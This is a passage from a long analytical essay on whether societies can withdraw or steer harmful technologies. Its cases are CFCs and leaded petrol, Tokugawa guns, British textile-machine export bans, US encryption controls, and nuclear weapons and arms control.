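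The ozone layer will take decades to recover because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the Antarctic recovery slightly later, by the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US atmospheric agency.

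The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years and attributed its size to unusual weather. A NASA-affiliated scientist estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000. The amount of these gases is a better measure, and over Antarctica it has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

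### Why CFCs went faster

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 1923 | about 1930 |
| First serious warning about the public | 1920s | 1974 |
| First lasting US limits | 1973 | 1978 |
| End in the United States | 1996 (road vehicles) | 1996 (new production, with exemptions) |
| End worldwide | 2021 (road vehicles) | 2010 (new production, with exemptions) |

After setting its first limits, the United States took 23 years to phase out leaded petrol and 18 to phase out CFCs. The time between the warning and the first limits differed much more, at almost fifty years for lead and four for CFCs.

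DuPont was a leading producer of both lead additives and CFCs, so the character of the companies does not explain why the two withdrawals differed. DuPont stood to lose if lead was withdrawn, because the main substitutes were alcohol and better refining, which other firms would supply. With CFCs, DuPont and its rivals could expect to sell the replacements themselves, probably at a higher price. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. Substitutes for many uses were not ready when governments signed the treaty, and companies had done little work on them while CFCs were cheap and legal. The decision to withdraw CFCs therefore helped bring about the substitutes, much as higher fuel prices led carmakers to patent cleaner engines.

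It also helped that fewer than about twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to negotiate with and inspect. But even fewer companies made the lead additive. Having few producers makes a product easier to control once a government has decided to act, but it can also help those producers dominate the research and delay that decision.

The harm from lead in exhaust was hard to see. Deaths at the refineries were obvious and led to bans within weeks, but nobody could tell by looking at a child that exhaust had lowered their IQ by a few points. Almost everyone breathed the same air, so doctors had no unexposed group for comparison until Patterson provided a baseline by measuring lead in old ice. The ozone hole, by contrast, appeared on satellite maps, and the public already feared skin cancer.

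A country that removes lead from its own petrol gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that gives up CFCs shares the benefit with everyone. Countries therefore have more reason to act early on lead, and may leave CFCs to others. The Montreal Protocol addressed this partly by barring members from trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers. Rich countries also set up a fund in 1990 to help developing ones pay for the change, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. Every country eventually ratified it, though it is hard to separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the fund. No treaty required countries to give up leaded petrol, and the poorest were mostly the last to do so.

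### The replacements

Ellul argued that technical solutions create new problems, and the main replacements for CFCs, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), seem to prove him right. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year, mostly because they were replacing CFCs and similar gases and people were buying more cooling equipment. Without new limits, their yearly emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

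Governments responded by extending the same treaty. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they agreed to cut HFCs by 80–85%, with deadlines between 2036 and 2047 depending on the country. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. One year's fall is weak evidence, and some developing countries do not have to start until 2028, but the Ozone Secretariat says almost all members have met their first targets. It expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

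Ellul's stronger claim, that a replacement would prove "no less disastrous" than what it replaced, fails for HFCs. They do not deplete the ozone layer, and they are mostly less harmful than CFCs as greenhouse gases. The HFC that became standard in car air conditioning traps roughly an eighth as much heat per kilogram over a century as the CFC it replaced. IISD, a sustainable development institute, quotes an estimate that the treaty's original limits will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

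Some of the newer refrigerants also cause problems, because they break down into very persistent chemicals of the PFAS family. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaigners raised this at the treaty's meeting in November 2026. Many American refiners replaced lead partly with MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks and contaminated drinking water until several states banned it. This was harmful, but far less so than lowering the intelligence of a generation. Ellul is right that people keep having to fix problems caused by their solutions, but he gives no good reason to think that the damage is equally large each time.

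His other objection, that every remedy extends organised control over people's lives, holds up better. Protecting the ozone layer now requires import licences, customs training, air-sampling stations and a fund worth $695 million for 2027–2029. Few people would prefer the ozone hole to these controls, but the controls have to continue for as long as CFCs are cheap and easy to make.

A pessimist could fairly point out that neither withdrawal required much sacrifice. People kept their cars and refrigerators, so both cases were also redirections of a larger technology. Still, they show that people can withdraw a profitable product worldwide when a substitute exists, which is enough to refute the steering claim in its general form. But withdrawal can be slow. Americans breathed leaded exhaust for half a century after Henderson's warning, and the ban did not reverse the harm already done to the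 children of the 1960s.

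## Firearms, textile machines and encryption: bans under outside competition

A country that gives up a better weapon or a cheaper way to spin cotton may become weaker than its rivals, which did not happen to countries that gave up leaded petrol or CFCs. This competition gives pessimists their strongest argument, because it requires only that rivals will use what others refuse, and not Ellul's claim that technique follows requirements of its own.

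### How competition selects technologies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave this argument a more careful form, which he called military-economic adaptationism. In his account, states, firms and other groups adopt different technologies and institutions for many reasons, including religion, habit and accident. Some of these choices make a group richer or better at fighting than its competitors. The stronger groups then conquer the weaker ones or take their markets, unless the weaker ones copy them in time. Either way, the technologies that give power become more common, even if nobody wanted a world in which everyone had them. The same reasoning underlies many arguments about nuclear proliferation and the race to build AI.

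Dafoe's theory, military-economic adaptationism, supplies the causal mechanism that Ellul's translator admitted was missing from Ellul's book. It is also compatible with Pinch and Bijker's findings on the bicycle, because Dafoe treats it as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a broader theory in which many different pressures can decide which designs survive. For the air-filled tyre, the pressure was cyclists' tastes, while in military-economic adaptationism it comes from war and trade, where taste matters much less.

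The pressure is stronger over long periods because small advantages compound. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%. After ten years the first economy is only 10% larger, a gap that people in the second country might accept in exchange for a quieter life. After a century it is more than two and a half times as large, and the first country can afford a much bigger army.

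The pressure is also stronger on large groups than on small ones. The Amish can refuse to own cars and still live safely because the country around them uses cars and defends them. The United States has no such protector. Dafoe thinks this difference in scale explains much of the disagreement between determinists and their critics. Historians who study one machine over twenty years see people making choices, while those who survey several centuries see technology moving in a general direction, and both may be right.

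The theory mainly supports the adoption claim. It supports the steering claim only where the harm comes from the same feature that gives the advantage. If a safer design is about as powerful, rivals lose little by choosing it.

Some statistical evidence suggests that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad followed twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. They found that countries adopted technologies faster in periods when power was spread more evenly among states and each had more rivals to worry about. They noted that new technologies hurt existing industries, which lobby governments to block them, and argued that governments are readier to overrule this lobbying when they fear foreign rivals. Stalin expressed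 this fear in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union had to catch up with the advanced countries in ten years or "go under".

The study has tens of thousands of observations, but the world has had only a few distributions of power since 1820, so the evidence is weaker than such a large sample would normally provide. All twenty technologies in the study succeeded, so the results show when countries hurried to adopt successful technologies, but not how often competing countries managed to refuse one.

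### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the most famous case of a country that supposedly refused a harmful technology. In 1543 Portuguese traders showed their matchlock muskets to the lord of the island of Tanegashima. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, he bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Guns became important in the civil wars that followed, which the Tokugawa family won. Its military government, the shogunate, ruled from 1603 until the 1860s.

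Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in a 1979 book that the Japanese then went back to the sword. He claimed they stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. If he was right, an advanced society abandoned a decisive weapon that it knew how to make.

But the archives don't support his account. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, explains that Japanese historians have rejected it since the 1980s, although English-speaking writers on gun control kept repeating it. The story usually begins with a 1588 order by the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi for peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. The order's next article mentioned only swords, and officials seem to have cared mostly about who could carry one in public, because swords marked out the warrior class. Peasants were allowed to keep guns for use against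 boars, deer and other animals that ate their crops.

Japanese peasants kept many guns. In parts of Kumamoto, one of the domains into which Japan was divided, they had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. These local counts don't give a national total, but they contradict the claim that Japan had given up the gun.

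The shogunate also kept guns. It restricted who could make and own them, but gunsmiths went on supplying its arsenals. After the sieges of Osaka in 1614 and 1615, Japan saw little fighting apart from a rebellion in 1637–38, so demand for weapons fell and muskets became display pieces in officials' homes. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* describes the elaborately decorated ones that the shogun's gunsmiths began making. European armies, which were still fighting each other, had replaced the matchlock by about 1700, while Japanese soldiers were still using it in 1850.

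In 1853 an American naval squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry entered the bay below the capital and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japanese rulers already knew that Britain had defeated China a decade earlier. The shogunate and its rivals among the domains hurried to buy foreign rifles and cannon and to learn how to make them. In 1868 two of those domains led an army, equipped with many imported rifles, that overthrew the shogunate. Fears within Japan also contributed to the change. Villagers had begun to think of their guns as weapons in the 1840s, when they grew afraid of masterless samurai and other wandering men.

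The controls on guns therefore lasted about 250 years. They were meant to keep order and preserve the rulers' position, and reducing harm in general was at most a by-product. There had never been a complete ban for Perry to break, but he ended the conditions in which old guns were good enough. Dafoe's theory would predict this pattern, because the pressure to improve weapons fell when the wars ended and returned when a stronger rival appeared.

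The case gives less support to pessimism about steering how a technology is used. For about two centuries, Japanese villagers owned thousands of guns but used them mainly on animals and hardly ever on one another. Japan seems to have escaped most of the gun's harms while keeping it, rather than by giving it up, as Perrin thought. That depended on a government strong enough to stop its subjects from fighting, and no government had that power over both Japan and the United States.

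### Britain's textile machines

While Japan's rulers limited a technology at home, the British government tried for almost 150 years to use its best machines and stop other countries from getting them. In 1696 Parliament banned the export of the frames that knitted stockings. In 1718 it made recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers a crime, and in 1774 it extended the export ban to tools for making cotton and linen. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists about ten such statutes for textiles and the metal trades. The ban came to cover separate parts, models and even drawings of the machines, and an official notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, warned shippers of this.

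John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades collecting English industrial secrets for France and recruiting English workmen to move there. *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites, describes several of the acts as a response to this kind of recruitment.

Britain's ban was hardest to enforce on skilled workers. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 having memorized the design of its machines, and within two years he had a mill running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, moved to what is now Belgium and was building spinning machines there by about 1800. In 1824 a committee of MPs concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop such workers from leaving, according to Hansard, the record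 of parliamentary debates. The committee also found that some stayed abroad because they wrongly believed the law would punish them if they came home. Parliament repealed the ban on their emigration the same year.

The ban on machines lasted until 1843. Customs officers found it very hard to tell forbidden machinery from the permitted kind, as the MP Joseph Hume told the Commons in February 1825 (Hansard). Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. A seized piece was worthless without the rest, so its owner could often buy it back for a token sum and export it after all. From the 1820s the government also granted licences for some machines but not others, and Jeremy judges that the policy became increasingly contradictory.

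British industry was divided over the ban on exporting machinery. Textile manufacturers petitioned Parliament in June 1825 to keep it, arguing, according to Hansard's summary, that "exclusive possession" of the machinery gave them immense advantages over foreigners. Machine makers wanted to sell their machines abroad. The mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing, complained that the law sacrificed their interests to those of the manufacturers who bought their machines.

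William Gladstone, the future prime minister, moved the repeal in August 1843, and his speech in Hansard is the best account of how the ban failed. He said that when foreign manufacturers depended on smuggled English machines, they paid about 50% more than their British competitors. By 1843 they could buy Belgian machines of similar quality for 20–30% more than the English price. He calculated that lifting the ban would lower the cost of foreign cloth by half a per cent at most. Belgian machinery exports had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a boom year. Gladstone also described an Italian buyer who had said the previous autumn that he would buy his machines from England if the ban were lifted, but had since ordered them from Belgium.

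Gladstone was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to make the ban look useless. Charles Hindley, who opposed him, thought the government could have enforced the ban by making every machine maker keep a register, since whole districts knew when a workshop was building for export. A register might have worked, but nobody had tried one, and it would not have closed the workshops in Belgium.

According to Gladstone's figures, the ban raised foreigners' costs for a time, so it probably delayed them somewhat. Rivals then got around it, first by paying smugglers and workmen, and later by making their own machines and taking Britain's customers. A ban like this encourages such efforts because everyone outside it gains by defeating it.

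The ban was meant to preserve an advantage, and it did nothing about the harm the machines caused in Britain. Parliament addressed that harm separately in 1833, when it barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children. It appointed only four inspectors for the whole country, and owners often evaded the law at first, but later acts strengthened it. Within about ten years, Parliament gave up trying to stop the machines from spreading and began to control how mill owners used them, which is hard to reconcile with the steering claim.

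### American encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Governments had a near-monopoly on strong encryption until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, published a method called public-key cryptography. Each user publishes one key, which anybody can use to scramble a message to them, and keeps secret a different key that unscrambles it. This lets two people who have never met exchange secrets. Mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, had worked out the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but researchers outside the agency discovered them independently.

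Until 1996, the US government classed encryption products as munitions under Cold War laws, and companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. In the mid-1990s, companies could readily export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key, which was common in the US, has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. Americans could legally use strong encryption, but Jarvis and Martin point out in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that many manufacturers did not want to make two versions and sold the weaker one everywhere.

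The government had two aims. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) says that it wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad to preserve its ability to eavesdrop. That ability was an advantage, like Britain's lead in spinning. The FBI also wanted to prevent harm at home. It warned in a classified 1992 report that unregulated encryption would give criminals an "electronic sanctuary".

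In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper Chip, a device meant to keep telephone calls private while still letting police listen in. It would encrypt calls with a strong secret algorithm from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one at the Commerce Department and one at the Treasury. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. Use of the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many that it would become the standard.

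Only two of the 320 public comments on the scheme were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. This was a serious problem because the scheme was voluntary, and the FBI apparently saw it too. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the bureau's documents, says the FBI believed this type of encryption had to be compulsory. Then in 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw. The chip sent a short block of data with each call so that the police could identify the key. Blaze showed that a user could try fake blocks until the system accepted one, and then talk without the police being able to listen in.

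Kehl and colleagues, who campaign against such controls, call this the chip's death blow, but the government continued to promote key escrow in other forms until about 1997. In October 1996, for example, it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys.

Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people who had taken part in the dispute to find out what finally ended the policy. One possible cause was Philip Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy, the best-known free encryption program, which had spread around the world despite the export rules. But the interviewees thought it was too hard to use to worry policymakers much. A federal judge had also ruled that computer code was speech protected by the constitution, though another court had upheld the controls. A former NSA official thought these cases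 and the public's anger were the main reason the policy ended.

Jarvis and Martin conclude that the deciding factor was the technology industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government held the keys. There was evidence for the argument. An industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, compared with 133 American ones, and the European Commission rejected key escrow in October 1997. But Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at the argument. He thought companies might have sold escrowed products in Turkey, for example, if Turkish authorities had kept the keys.

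If Baker is right, competition defeated the policy partly because officials expected it to, much as Webster's technology directors bought new equipment for fear of being left behind. We don't know how many customers American firms would have lost, so the case is good evidence that governments give way when they fear foreign competition, but weaker evidence that they had no choice.

In September 1999 the White House removed almost all limits on exporting retail encryption. The controls had lasted for 23 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, and they held back strong encryption in ordinary products. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted encryption that had been deliberately weakened in the 1990s to comply with the controls, which attackers could exploit. People disagree about whether the failure of the controls was harmful, since encryption hides crimes but also protects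 bank accounts and medical records from criminals.

Software was always likely to get past export controls faster than textile machines got past Britain's ban, because a program could reach another country in seconds, while a spinning machine had to go by ship. Printed code could also go by post. The US government let Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* be sold abroad with encryption code on its pages, but refused permission to export a disk with the same code.

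### Explaining survivors after the event

Dafoe's theory faces an objection familiar from biology. If "fit" just means whatever survived, then the survival of the fittest explains nothing. Someone who sees that the rifle or the spinning machine spread can conclude that competition favoured it. Had it failed to spread, they could have said that the competition was too weak or the advantage too small. Walton (2019) warns in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that military historians can slip into such deterministic explanations without saying so.

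Dafoe replies by appealing to scope conditions, the circumstances in which a theory is meant to hold. He expects competition to decide outcomes at large scales, where states or whole economies compete over long periods, and to leave much more room for choice elsewhere. The mechanism also implies that competition decides outcomes only when rivals can threaten one another, the technology makes a large difference to their power, and a country that refuses it has nobody to protect it.

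This is a good answer if someone checks the conditions before looking at the outcome. Milner and Solstad came close to this by measuring the distribution of power separately from the spread of technology. Japan also fits the conditions, but it is an easier test because everyone already knew the outcome. A much harder test for the theory would be a group of fierce rivals who all knew how to make a powerful weapon and left it alone for generations.

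Even where the theory's conditions hold, rivals may be able to change the terms on which they compete. The Montreal Protocol did this by cutting off trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out the more expensive choice. None of the three governments in this section tried anything similar. Britain wanted to keep its rivals behind, so it had nothing to offer them in return for cooperation. The United States did ask other countries to support key escrow, but most of those that took a position refused, partly because they thought it would endanger their citizens' privacy.

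## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides. They meet all of Dafoe's conditions for competition to decide the outcome, since rivals could destroy each other, the weapons greatly increased their power, and the strongest rivals had no one to protect them. A pessimist can point out that the US government used the atomic bomb and built the hydrogen bomb over the objections of scientists who understood these weapons. An opponent can answer that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today and that nobody has exploded one in war since August 1945.

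### The bomb after the German threat had gone

British scientists began work on an atomic bomb early in the Second World War because they feared that Germany would build one first. The work then moved to the United States and became the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who took part, later wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that this fear was unfounded. He wrote that Germany had practically abandoned its project as early as 1942, though the Allies did not learn this until late 1944.

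Rotblat already had doubts. The Independent reports that in 1944 he heard an American general say the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He resigned when he learned that there was no German bomb, and left before Christmas. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. He later recalled that most of his colleagues had stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

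Germany surrendered in May 1945. In June seven scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, and predicted that a surprise attack would set off an arms race. A few days later four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

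Stopping Hitler had never been the government's only reason for building the bomb. The officials in charge had discussed the Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943, and the war with Japan was still going on two years later, so the government still had a reason to continue after the scientists' reason had disappeared. The project had cost nearly two billion dollars, and its continuation resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, in which an organisation with an expensive new means finds another end for it, but the government already had this other end in mind. The episode is good evidence that one person's refusal changes little in a project of that size, but weaker evidence that nobody could have stopped it, because the people with the authority to do so never wanted to.

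### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 the US government considered forgoing the hydrogen bomb before it had built one. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb that August, and the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the "Super". In this bomb, an atomic explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met for two days in October, and all eight members present advised against an all-out effort.

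Some of their reasons were technical. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but they saw no way to find out whether a design worked except to build and explode it. They also doubted that the bomb would be a bargain. The majority estimated that it would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The difference comes from geometry. A blast spreads through a volume, so its radius grows with the cube root of its energy, and the area it destroys grows with the square of that radius:

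area ∝ energy^(2/3)

A thousandfold increase in energy therefore gives ten times the radius and a hundred times the area.

The committee objected on moral grounds that nobody could confine such a weapon to a military target. Since adding more deuterium would make the explosion larger without limit, six members wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. They also argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used one, America's many atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

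The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test its bomb and others would probably detect the test. None of the eight opposed nuclear weapons as such, and the same report called for more effort on small atomic bombs for the battlefield.

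The commissioners were also divided. In a memorandum printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told President Truman that they could not settle the question themselves. The military chiefs said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice. In public he said it was his duty to make sure the country could defend itself against any aggressor. A few days later he told his staff that nobody wanted to use the bomb but that he needed it to bargain with the Russians.

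The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. In 1952 the United States also tested an atomic bomb about thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. York thought that with such bombs in its stockpile, the United States could have let the Soviet Union test a hydrogen bomb first and still caught up before the balance of power changed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and built the bomb anyway.

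Both men could be right, since American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet bomb, but the United States might have been safe without racing to build its own. Nobody offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered it. MacKenzie (1996) points out in *Knowing Machines* that people's expectations about a technology often help to bring it about. Truman's expectations certainly did, though he was also right about what the Soviets could do.

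This is the best evidence in the nuclear record for the pessimistic thesis. Well-informed advisers recommended restraint and gave reasons that a president could understand, but fear of a rival outweighed them. The advice also hurt Oppenheimer. At the 1954 hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance, a lawyer pressed him on whether he had opposed the whole programme or only a rushed one, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

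### How many countries built the bomb

By March 1963, four countries had tested nuclear weapons. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. There were six by 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

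Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he said his forecast would come true "unless we are successful". He was warning about what would happen without new policies, and governments did adopt some. But others kept making similar forecasts. After India's test in 1974, according to Bunk, an American history site, the CIA said that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to follow, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did.

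In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counted roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments had undertaken or considered, and said that they had abandoned most of them. Bleek's more detailed count in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) partly supports him. Bleek found that 31 countries had at least explored a programme, 17 of them had launched one, and 10 had acquired deliverable weapons. The other 21 countries, about two thirds of the total, never acquired nuclear weapons.

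However, 14 of those 21 never launched a programme. Of the 17 countries that did, only seven stopped before they had a weapon. Another announcement of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes, which would reduce the seven to six. Most governments that launched a programme therefore built a weapon, and Maas's majority depends on counting those that only considered building one.

Both counts also leave out countries that could have built a bomb but hardly considered it. Canada, for example, took part in the wartime project but never made a weapon of its own. Including such countries would make restraint look more common, but someone would have to judge which ones had a good enough reason to want the bomb.

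The figure of nine also leaves out Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which have hosted American nuclear weapons. *Not That Bad* (2023), a review of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, excludes these countries because they do not own or control the weapons, but considers the arrangement contrary to the spirit of the rules.

### Why countries stopped

Political scientists often explain these decisions by a country's security. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, classify each case by how serious a threat the country faced, how strong it was compared with its enemies, and how well an ally protected it. They argue that a country with a reliable ally has little need for a bomb, and that a weak country without one may be attacked before it can build a bomb.

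South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when American troops were leaving, and gave it up after its ally, the United States, threatened to withdraw its support. Taiwan twice stopped its own programme under American pressure. Iraq had no protector, and Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's programme. Robison and his co-authors found that, in general, the closer a country came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the more likely others were to attack it, and that the risk fell sharply once it had them.

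American officials chose to offer protection and to threaten allies who wanted their own bomb, and they could have done otherwise, so these cases were not luck. South Korea's restraint was partly forced from its own point of view, but for the world as a whole the policy worked. However, a guarantee of this kind persuades a country to forgo nuclear weapons because its protector has them, so it can keep the number of nuclear states low but can't bring it to zero.

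Sweden had more freedom to choose. It was neutral and rich, with the Soviet Union across the Baltic, and in the 1950s its scientists worked on a bomb while its politicians argued about whether to build one. The governing Social Democrats were split. The armed forces wanted the bomb at first, but then realised that it would take money from their aircraft and ships. Some officials also assumed that the United States would come to Sweden's aid even without a treaty requiring it. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the work. Moral objections, cost and an unofficial guarantee were all reasons not to build the bomb, and it is hard to say which of them was necessary.

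South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. Workers had taken the bombs apart by mid-1991, and he told the public in 1993. When de Klerk made the decision, the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Many people suspect that it also did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. The bombs had therefore lost most of their value to the people who gave them up. Even so, the case is a counterexample to the common claim that a technology, once invented, is never given up.

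Ukraine is a less clear case of withdrawal. In 1991 it inherited the world's third largest nuclear stockpile. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, explains that Ukraine did not have operational control of the weapons but could have developed them into an independent programme. In 1994 it agreed to hand them to Russia in exchange for security "assurances" from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Nobody can say whether a nuclear Ukraine would have been safer, but other governments are likely to remember that the assurances did not prevent these attacks.

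### Weapons that nobody built

Maas also lists nuclear weapons that people designed but never built. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, proposed a bomb with the force of ten billion tons of TNT, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. This is a poor example of restraint, because the geometry that the 1949 committee had noticed makes very large bombs wasteful. Ten one-megaton bombs destroy more than twice the area that a single ten-megaton bomb does. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961 but never put the design into regular service. As missiles became more accurate, both sides moved to smaller warheads. Ellul could fairly claim this as an example of automatism, since military planners compared the methods and kept the efficient one.

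The nuclear-powered cruise missile was a more tempting idea. In the 1950s and 1960s, an American project aimed to build one that would draw in air, heat it with an unshielded reactor and fly almost any distance. Engineers successfully tested the engine on the ground in Nevada, but the government cancelled the project in 1964. Ballistic missiles could already reach the Soviet Union much faster, and nobody had found a safe place to fly a reactor that spread radioactivity.

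Russia later revived the idea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that in October 2025 Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometres. Earlier tests had failed catastrophically, and the missile is probably still several years from service. The American decision therefore delayed the weapon by about sixty years but did not prevent its development.

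### Tests, warheads and treaties

The first major success of nuclear arms control was a treaty, sought by Kennedy, that redirected nuclear testing. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. By September 1963, Kennedy told reporters, more than 90 governments had signed. France and China did not, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more often after the treaty than before it, so it did little to slow the development of weapons. But it removed most of the radioactive fallout, which had been reaching people in milk and other food.

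The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. It has never come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Most governments have still acted as though it were in force. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, only North Korea announced any nuclear tests.

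The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by about 83%, from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 (Federation of American Scientists) to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026 (SIPRI). Part of this was routine disposal, since even NuclearBan.US's *The Good News*, a page by campaigners for abolition, says that most of the dismantled weapons were obsolete. The timing suggests that politics also mattered. Sauer, a political scientist, notes that Washington and Moscow reached their largest number of agreements when relations improved at the end of the Cold War. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter gave up on a treaty that he had already signed. The treaties probably did less to create goodwill than to help both sides act on it, by setting limits that each could check.

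The trend now seems to be reversing. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number available for military use rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745. China is expanding its arsenal fastest and now has about 620 warheads. In March 2026 the French president ordered an increase in his country's arsenal and said that France would stop publishing its size.

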